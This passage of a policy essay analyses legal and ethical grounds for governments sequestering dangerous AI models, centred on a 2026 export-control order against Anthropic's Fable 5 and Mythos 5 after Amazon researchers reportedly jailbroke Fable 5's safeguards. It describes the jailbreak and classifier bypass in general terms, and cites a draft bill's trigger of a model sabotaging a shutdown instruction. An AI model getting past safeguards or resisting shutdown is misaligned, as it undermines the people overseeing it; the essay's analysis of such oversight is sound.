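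The government does not need to win that argument, because courts in later cases have accepted that software can be partly expressive while upholding restrictions on what it does. If a restriction is not aimed at the content of speech, the government has to show only that it is substantially related to an important public interest. An order that stopped anyone from running a model because it could attack hospitals would probably meet that test. Content-based restrictions must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is much harder to show. Mark and Scher point out that in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods of resolving conflicts, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. They think judges would more readily accept that reasoning for AI and biological weapons than for loss of control, which some judges might find too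 abstract.

Research notes and draft papers are the hardest material to take lawfully. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that officials could not remove a bookshop's entire stock from circulation because they had probable cause to think it obscene. A judge first had to hear both sides and decide whether it was. A laboratory's notebooks have more constitutional protection than obscene books, which have none. The custodian could reduce the problem by copying the notes and leaving the originals, but that would not sequester the research, because the laboratory would still have it.

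A government order forbidding staff to publish what they know would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. American courts presume such bans are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country before a court could forbid it. This test comes from a separate opinion that only one other justice joined, though Mark and Scher present it as the Court's own. Another judge did rely on it in 1979, in the one American case that closely resembles a dispute over dangerous AI research.

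### The hydrogen bomb article of 1979

Howard Morland, a freelance journalist and former Air Force pilot with little training in physics, set out in 1978 to figure out how a hydrogen bomb works. He read public sources, visited weapons plants and interviewed people who worked on the subject. He wanted to show that official secrecy hid very little from a determined foreign government and mainly kept the American public out of the debate. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish his article in its April 1979 issue.

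A copy reached the Department of Energy, whose officials concluded that parts of it were restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act. They offered to help rewrite it, but the editors refused, and the government went to court. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication, and on 26 March he extended the ban until a full trial.

Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building one would still take enormous resources and skill. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage its freedom of speech, but wrongly letting it publish could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He found that the government had met both the requirements of the Atomic Energy Act and Stewart's test.

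Supporters of sequestration would make this same argument, that the harm would be vast and irreversible, and a federal judge accepted it without a firm estimate of how likely the harm was. But he had stronger grounds than an AI regulator might have, because nobody doubted that hydrogen bombs worked and Congress had passed a law restricting exactly this kind of information.

The ban soon looked pointless. In May a researcher working with the magazine's defenders found reports with detailed weapons information on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that developed the first atomic bomb. The government replied that somebody had declassified them by mistake, and Warren kept the ban in place. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information about nuclear weapons, then put much of the same material into a letter to a senator and sent copies to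 newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether Warren was right. Mark and Scher conclude that there is still no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative danger, even an existential one. They wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive potential. Since then, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have broken into other organisations' systems. The reported break-ins would give a court concrete evidence to consider, but they would fall far short of proving a catastrophe.

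The ban lasted about six months and failed because other people could find the same information. It was also much narrower than sequestration, since nobody seized the magazine's presses or files and the editors could print everything else. A judge willing to forbid a few technical passages might well refuse to let the government take a laboratory's entire research record.

### When the government would have to pay

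The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. An owner can usually sue for payment but cannot use the amendment to stop the order, so it affects the price of sequestration more than its legality. Mark and Scher leave the subject out of their analysis, although they note that the government might owe compensation for restricting a model's release.

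In two cases from the Second World War, whether the government owed compensation depended largely on whether it had taken possession. In 1943 the government took over coal mines to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court later held that it had to compensate one of the owners, the Pewee Coal Company, even though the takeover lasted only a few months. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that their miners would move to more useful work. The mines stayed closed until 1945, but the owners lost their claim for compensation in 1958 because the government had never occupied the mines or used their equipment.

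On this reasoning, a custodian who removes a laboratory's drives or takes control of its data centre has probably taken property from the first day, and the length of the order affects only how much the government owes. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that a trade secret can also be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the owner of a secret training method could claim compensation for that too.

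A freeze that leaves everything on the laboratory's premises is more like the gold mines. Courts then weigh the owner's losses, the investment the owner reasonably expected to recover and the nature of the government's action. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, though it thought a delay of more than a year deserved special scepticism. An open-ended freeze becomes harder to defend as the years pass, but no court has set how long it can last before it becomes a taking. Lower courts have generally refused to treat the freezing of foreign-linked assets as a taking, even when it lasted for years.

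The government would also argue that it owes nothing for removing a danger. In 1941 the US Army destroyed oil terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and the Supreme Court later denied their owners compensation for them. Officials could make the same argument about a model that a hostile state was about to steal. The argument is weaker for accelerators, which are harmless once wiped, and weaker still if the government later uses what it took.

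Compensation could be large. At the depreciation rate assumed earlier, the chips in the invented case would lose about $832 million in value over a five-year hold. The government might also owe something for lost customers. When the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for most of the war, the Supreme Court ruled that fair payment had to reflect the customers the business lost in the meantime. If courts applied that rule to an AI company, compensation could reach a good part of the $20 billion total. Having to pay that much would at least make the officials who ordered sequestration take its cost seriously.

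### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission direct authority over general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category.

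The Commission can demand documents and can evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

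None of this goes as far as sequestration. Withdrawal stops a product from reaching new customers. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as returning it to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, so a recalled model may go back to the company that built it. The Commission cannot take custody of weights or seal accelerators. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, when a dangerous model may exist only inside a laboratory. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, so any European sequestration order would have to rest on national law.

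The United Kingdom has no statute written for frontier AI, but its general emergency law is broader than anything in force in the United States. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make regulations for the "requisition or confiscation of property (with or without compensation)" when an emergency that has happened or is about to happen threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The need for the regulations must also be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate. The regulations could cover drives and accelerators, since these are property, and a minister could argue that an imminent theft of model weights was such an emergency.

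British law mainly limits how long the regulations last. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can then make new ones. This would suit a short hold while officials gather evidence. Renewing them every month for years would abuse a law meant for floods, epidemics and attacks, and ministers did not use that law even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

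### Bills that would go further

Members of the US Congress proposed several new powers in 2025 and 2026, none of which had become law by the start of December. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would require developers to give the Department of Energy their models' weights, code and training data on request. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that refused could not release its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would run classified tests and develop options for Congress, including "potential nationalization". Developers would keep their own copies of this material and their chips. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

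The draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), proposed by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran and dated 13 July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to stop running a model after a serious incident. The developer would have to preserve the weights and the records of what the model did, and government inspectors could check that it had obeyed. Because the order would have no end date, it could keep a model out of use indefinitely, but the developer would retain custody of the model on its own premises.

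A classified evaluation could not trigger the kill-switch power by itself. The draft requires an incident "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", such as the model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. The power also covers only companies that offer a model to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These conditions would reassure companies that officials could not act on a forecast alone, but they would also exclude a new laboratory's unreleased model.

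The maximum fine for disobeying a shutdown order would be $20 million a day. In the invented case, fines at that rate would take 1,000 days to reach the $20 billion cost of sequestration. A company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the fines, although it would also risk an injunction. DW similarly noted that the bill would still rely on the cooperation of private companies.

The bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest. They would stop all training and modification of models above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department issued safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order dangerous systems to be disconnected, modified or disabled, and could seek forfeiture of the intellectual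 property and assets involved in a violation. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems partly as those that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks".

These powers would cover data and hardware, but they are meant to punish violations and get rid of banned systems. MeriTalk reports that the new agency would oversee the destruction of any superintelligence, which would leave nothing to re-examine if the finding proved wrong. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, criticizes the definition, arguing that AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. That objection is fair, based on the wording of the summary. The bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, but TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an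 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the legislation in the next one.

Under a draft bill backed by Anthropic, a federal judge would make the final decision on whether to halt a model's release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* relays a Politico report that independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an impending danger, and the department would then take the evidence to court. The danger would have to involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion of damage. No other agency could order a halt. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible protection, even though Anthropic would benefit from a law that makes it harder to stop its products.

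Senators were also negotiating a broader bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The blocking power described in that title would again leave the weights and chips with the developer.

### A developer that locks away its own work

A company can sequester its own model without a statute. Its board can order staff to encrypt the weights, restrict the research notes and switch off the machines. The First and Fifth Amendments don't apply, because they limit only the government. The company can act on evidence that would not satisfy a court, and it knows where its copies are, which makes it easier to secure them all.

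Scientists did something similar before the atomic bomb existed. Mark and Scher recount how the physicist Leo Szilard and others began withholding nuclear research in 1940, before the American government demanded it. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a faulty measurement, rejected graphite and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. The German programme had other problems too, so nobody can say how much the secrecy delayed it. But the secrecy had almost no downside, and it worked partly because few people could have done the same measurement.

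A voluntary lock is also easy to undo. The board that closes the archive can reopen it months later, perhaps because investors have lost patience or a rival has released something better. Confidentiality agreements only partly restrict former employees, and the company may not be able to seal chips that it rents from a cloud provider. The company could make the lock harder to undo by signing a contract that gives shares of the key to outside institutions, with agreed conditions for release.

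Officials might prefer such a contract to a formal order because it avoids most of the legal obstacles, but they would have to be careful how they asked for it. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not threaten private companies with legal trouble to suppress speech that the government could not suppress directly. A laboratory that agreed to lock away its research under such a threat could later challenge the arrangement in court.

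### What a new statute would have to specify

A sequestration statute would need to define the danger precisely. It should specify whether test results are enough or whether someone must first be harmed, and it should cover models used only by their developer. A definition based on specific abilities, such as attacking a power grid without human help, would be safer than one based on general intelligence. Congress would also have to state explicitly that officials may take custody of privately owned weights and hardware, since courts are unlikely to read that power into vague language.

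A sequestration statute should set different rules for short and long holds. A named official could freeze a laboratory's data and machines for a few weeks on modest evidence, much as health inspectors may seize diseased food before its owner gets a hearing. Keeping them longer should require a judge's approval and at least the civil standard of proof. The statute would also need to set a date by which each order must be renewed, because otherwise every order would be indefinite by default.

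The statute should list what the order covers, including checkpoints, backups, training data, code and copies held by cloud providers or outside testers. Hardware should probably have its own, shorter time limit. If officials want to stop the laboratory from renting replacement chips, the statute must explicitly authorize that, since a power to seize property does not include a power to forbid contracts. Any ban on publishing research should apply only to particular technical details. Mark and Scher list four safeguards for licensing schemes that restrict speech, which would also suit such a ban: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court and a burden of proof on the government.

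Congress should also forbid the custodian to run the model except for approved defensive or safety work, and should name the institutions that hold shares of the key. It should decide in advance how to calculate compensation. Paying market rent for idle chips would be straightforward, but lost business is much harder to value, especially when the government has just called the company's product too dangerous to use.

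Speed matters most at the start. Mark and Scher calculate that a federal agency collecting the same information from ten or more companies can spend 208 days on notices and paperwork before a 60-day review by the White House budget office. They propose that Congress exempt AI rules from much of this process. An order against one laboratory would not need to go through the process, but the general testing and reporting rules that produce the evidence for the order might. Congress would therefore have to pass the statute well before anyone needed to use it.

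## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US had no statute written for dangerous models, so in June 2026 the government used export controls to restrict two that Anthropic had just released. The order was far milder than sequestration, because nobody took the company's weights or chips, and staff who were US citizens or permanent residents could lawfully keep running and training the models. But it led Anthropic to withdraw its best models within hours. The order had no end date, and officials had not given Anthropic their evidence in writing.

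### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it.

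Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. One official said the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, could access either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

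Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let some American institutions use Mythos 5 again, more than 100 by the count in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, as *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reported.

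Some accounts give a different sequence. Thubron wrote in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 with nationality checks while the order was in force. This is almost certainly wrong, because the company's timeline includes no such step and Fable 5 was still restricted on 26 June.

### The letter and its legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and that public restrictions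 often follow. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

The department did not publish the letter, but Reuters had seen a copy by 15 June and Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Lutnick relied on two legal grounds in the letter.

One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they believed the section required.

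The other ground was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this choice odd, because the order covered foreigners of every nationality and Lutnick did not explain which intelligence uses he had in mind.

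Semafor reported that American officials were concerned Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern fits the regulation better, but if that was the danger, the obvious remedy was to cut off the partner.

### Whether using a model is exporting it

Somebody abroad who uses Fable 5 sends questions to a server and receives answers, but does not receive the model's weights. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, cite Commerce Department advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the department's website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. House members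 evidently thought the department lacked this power.

Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review argues that using a model does not meet this definition either, because the user never sees the weights or the code. In a 2016 rule, the department explained that "potential access" is not a release, since it does not reveal the technology.

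The department's best reply is that remote use can pass on some of a model's ability through distillation, in which somebody asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that foreign laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. That is a good argument about what the current rule covers, but it does not show that distillation is harmless.

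Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". He suggests that a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. On that theory the government could restrict those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use it would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block them. The legal question therefore depended on the disputed evidence.

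Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to the weights. A control on the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the people needed to fix the problem, but not ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

### The dispute over the evidence

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, made the government's case publicly. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Amazon is a major investor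 in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had a financial reason not to raise a false alarm.

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said it had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. It added that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any developer, and that nearly all new releases would stop if withdrawing a model over a narrow jailbreak became the general standard.

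By the end of June, Anthropic had reviewed Amazon's report with the government. It acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which its first statement had not mentioned. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

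The company ran these tests on its own product while trying to get it back on sale. The tests are specific enough for the government to repeat, and no official seems to have published a different result.

The two sides disagreed mainly about what kind of jailbreak Amazon had found. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety around the harmful ones. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous task, and a universal one unlocks a range of dangerous tasks. Anthropic considered the jailbreak Amazon found to be minor.

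In the decision rule used earlier, this affects r, the share of the risk that the order would remove. Withdrawing Fable 5 removed almost none of the risk if the jailbreak provided only what other models already offered, but much more if somebody was about to unlock everything that Mythos 5 could do. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) relays a report that, four days before the order, the head of testing at Britain's AI security institute had spoken of "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. That would be a better reason for alarm than Amazon's report. But the account is third-hand, and Anthropic maintained on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

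There was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would measure how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the method. Anthropic says Amazon's method would score close to zero on the first measure. A government could not rely on a scale written by developers unless outsiders did the scoring.

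Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter in which security specialists asked the administration to lift the restrictions. More than 80 people had signed it by 14 June and nearly 150 by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the National Security Agency. They argued that the weakness Amazon had flagged existed in other leading models too, and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

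The signatories' expertise makes their letter strong evidence that the known facts did not justify the order, but weaker evidence about anything the government was keeping secret. Some signatories also worked for companies that might have wanted to use the models.

### The claim about classified systems

At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". According to Blaze News, he was repeating what he had been told by General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. Warner's claim goes further than the Associated Press report, whose anonymous source described weaknesses found during a Project Glasswing test, not break-ins.

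Sacks and Anthropic both traced the order to the jailbreak, though the timing might suggest a link to Warner's remarks, which he made the day before Lutnick sent his letter. Even if Warner's account is right, it concerns what Mythos could do for authorised testers, not whether a stranger could get past the safeguards on Fable 5.

### Why the government lifted the controls

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the method in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that method in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If they did rate the old safeguards that highly, it is harder to see why the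 government needed the models withdrawn.

Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Lutnick based his decision of 30 June partly on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases present and future models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power. The government therefore gained influence over later releases as well as a repaired safeguard. Search Engine Journal reports that Lutnick wrote online that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although no federal statute required their approval.

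Both sides had other reasons to settle. Rozenshtein noted that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argued that the episode had encouraged them to build their own models by showing that they could lose access to an American one overnight. The lifting of the controls is therefore poor evidence of how large the original danger was or how much the new classifier reduced it.

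### How the order compares with the criteria

The public evidence for the order was one report from one company. That is not enough to support an indefinite order, which should require confirmation from a second evaluator and an estimate of how much of the risk the order would remove. It might have supported a hold of a week or two while engineers examined the jailbreak. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, but the order did not limit it to that.

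Sacks says officials asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw the model, so they may have tried a milder measure before the order. Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence suggests that the company had little information to guide a repair. The government could also have begun with the arrangement it reached on 26 June, under which approved defenders kept Mythos 5. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards, which makes sense because officials could vet the institutions that used it.

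Fortune (2026) cites reports that the White House gave Anthropic only 90 minutes to comply with a vague order. Such haste makes sense when a thief might copy a model's weights, but these weights were not moving, and the public had already been using Fable 5 for three days. A day of technical discussion would have shown that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so an order aimed at foreigners would also shut out Americans.

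Lutnick's letter named a category of danger without giving the facts behind it. The four members of Congress asked him what tests supported the finding, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary, so secrecy was not a good reason to withhold them.

The lack of reasons also made it hard to dismiss the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted the company over its limits on military use, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the new order. The government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities. In August a judge ruled that the blacklisting was unlawful retaliation, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts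 to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. She did not decide whether the June order was lawful.

No independent body is known to have reviewed the order. The Commerce Department imposed it, reconsidered it and lifted it, and the centre that tested the safeguards belongs to the same department. The only known court challenge came from a customer, Legion, a small Californian company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers. Legion sued on 23 June, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Anthropic, which was negotiating with the officials Legion was suing, did not join the suit and told reporters it was "grateful to the administration".

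*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped its claims after the order was lifted. The court therefore never decided whether using a model counts as exporting it.

Lutnick's letter gave no end date and said the licence requirement would apply "until further notice" (News Times, 2026). An official told Axios on 12 June that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could do little to bring that about. Lutnick eventually cited different conditions, which the company learned through negotiation.

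Lutnick also kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. The law firm Spencer Fane warned afterwards that companies would face the same uncertainty until the government made lasting rules through a public process. Nothing published since suggests that the Commerce Department has made its letter a general rule, so other developers still do not know what would lead it to send them a similar letter.

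## How a decision with secret grounds could be legitimate

Even if a court had upheld the June order, Anthropic's customers would have had little reason to think it was right, because they could not see the evidence. An order is legal if the official who gave it had the power to do so and followed the required procedure, whereas it is legitimate if the people it binds have good reason to accept it, even when it seriously harms them.

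An order can be legal without being legitimate. If Congress let one official close any laboratory without explanation, the official's orders would be legal, but the laboratories would have little reason to respect them. Legitimacy matters because people who think an order is a pretext will do as little as the law requires, and sequestration depends on their cooperation. A custodian needs engineers to reveal where the copies are, and evaluators need other companies to keep offering their models for testing.

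### The argument against secret grounds

A government that forces people to give something up owes them reasons they can examine. If it hides the reasons, they cannot tell a justified order from a mistaken or self-serving one. In the invented case, the laboratory would bear much of a $20 billion cost without learning whether the evaluators had tested the right version of its model.

Elections do little to solve this problem. The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* that they work as a check only if voters have the information to judge how officials have performed. Voters can't distinguish a president who sequesters a harmless model from one who prevents a disaster, because no disaster occurs in either case.

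Immanuel Kant wrote in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not be made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this test applies only to the principle, so it may leave room for keeping the action secret. A government could openly announce a policy of locking up models able to cause mass death and withholding the technical details, but not a policy of locking up the work of companies it dislikes and calling the evidence secret.

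But Kant's test is hypothetical, and officials can easily persuade themselves that their own principles would pass. The legal philosopher David Luban, whom the encyclopedia quotes, thinks the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that they will become public.

Another defence of secrecy starts from the nature of authority. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* connects the problem to the idea that political authority is "content-independent", meaning that a command binds people because of its source, whatever it tells them to do. Drivers obey a speed limit without reading the traffic study behind it, and a laboratory might likewise have reason to obey an order without seeing the evidence. But drivers can usually ask for the study, and somebody will complain if it is nonsense. A laboratory subject to a secret finding has to trust the authority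 without that protection.

### Public rules for keeping secrets

The main reply to the argument against secret grounds is "Democratic Secrecy", a 1999 essay by the Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson. Citizens need to know what officials are doing to hold them to account, but some policies that citizens want would fail if officials disclosed them. Thompson concludes that some of the best reasons for secrecy rest on the same democratic values that favour openness. He proposes keeping the secret while debating in public whether officials should be allowed to keep secrets of that kind, and on what conditions.

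Unmarked police cars are a familiar example. The public can know that the police use them, and a city council can debate how many to have and what officers may do in them. Only the cars' locations stay secret. A driver ticketed by an officer in one has been treated under rules the public could have changed.

Suppose Congress had debated and passed a sequestration statute before the evaluation in the invented case, and the statute allowed an indefinite order only if two independent evaluations agreed, the danger was more likely than not, and a pause would not be enough. The laboratory could have lobbied against these terms and would have known them when it invested its money, which is much better than first learning them when officials arrived to enforce the order.

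Even if the rules for sequestration were public, the laboratory would not know whether its model met the conditions, because it could not check a secret test result. Public rules give it a good reason to accept the order only if somebody it can trust has read the evidence and confirmed that officials followed the rules. The rules also have to be specific, because a statute that allowed officials to lock up "dangerous models" would leave them to decide which models are dangerous.

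Thompson also considers disclosing secrets after a delay, which gives officials a reason to behave well if they expect to be around when the secrets are released. Delayed disclosure would be less help to a laboratory that had gone out of business by then.

### Which facts are dangerous to publish

Public rules should also include a way to decide which facts to keep secret. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, and sometimes just from showing that something is possible. An attention hazard comes from pointing to facts that are already public, which can save someone who wants to do harm from searching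 through countless possible methods.

Applied to the invented case, these categories would keep much less secret than a blanket classification would:

| Information | Danger in publishing it | What officials could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, attack code and test transcripts | Data hazard | The hashes of the files in custody |
| Test questions and exact thresholds | Developers could train models to pass | The kind of test and its estimated error rates |
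| How the model would cause the harm | Idea hazard | The broad type of harm, such as cyberattack |
| The existence of the order | Attention hazard | The date, the laboratory and the reason for any delay in announcing it |
| The legal basis, the deciding office and the renewal date | Very little | All of it |

The attention hazard is the best argument for hiding the order itself, but hiding it may not work. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A laboratory's closure would also be hard to hide, so foreign intelligence services would probably learn little new from a short public statement.

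Bostrom catalogued the ways information can cause harm and deliberately did not weigh them against the benefits of publishing. Showing that a fact is an information hazard is therefore not enough to justify keeping it secret. For example, publishing an account of the model's abilities might also help hospitals and power companies protect themselves.

His definition also covers only true information. If the finding is false, secrecy hides it from the people most likely to notice the mistake. Officials cannot know at the time whether the finding is false, but in the earlier example a single positive finding was wrong about 85% of the time. Even a false finding can include dangerous details, such as a real flaw that the model found, so officials should not publish the whole file. They should let more experts see it when the evidence is weak.

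### United States v. Reynolds

A 1953 American court case shows what can happen when the rules for secrecy are public but nobody outside the government reads the secret. On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of three surviving crew members.

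The Air Force first argued that its regulations kept such reports confidential. The trial judge, William Kirkpatrick, rejected this. Air Force Secretary Thomas Finletter then formally claimed secrecy on the ground that the plane had been on a highly secret mission. The Air Force's top lawyer swore that releasing the documents would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. The government offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything that was not classified.

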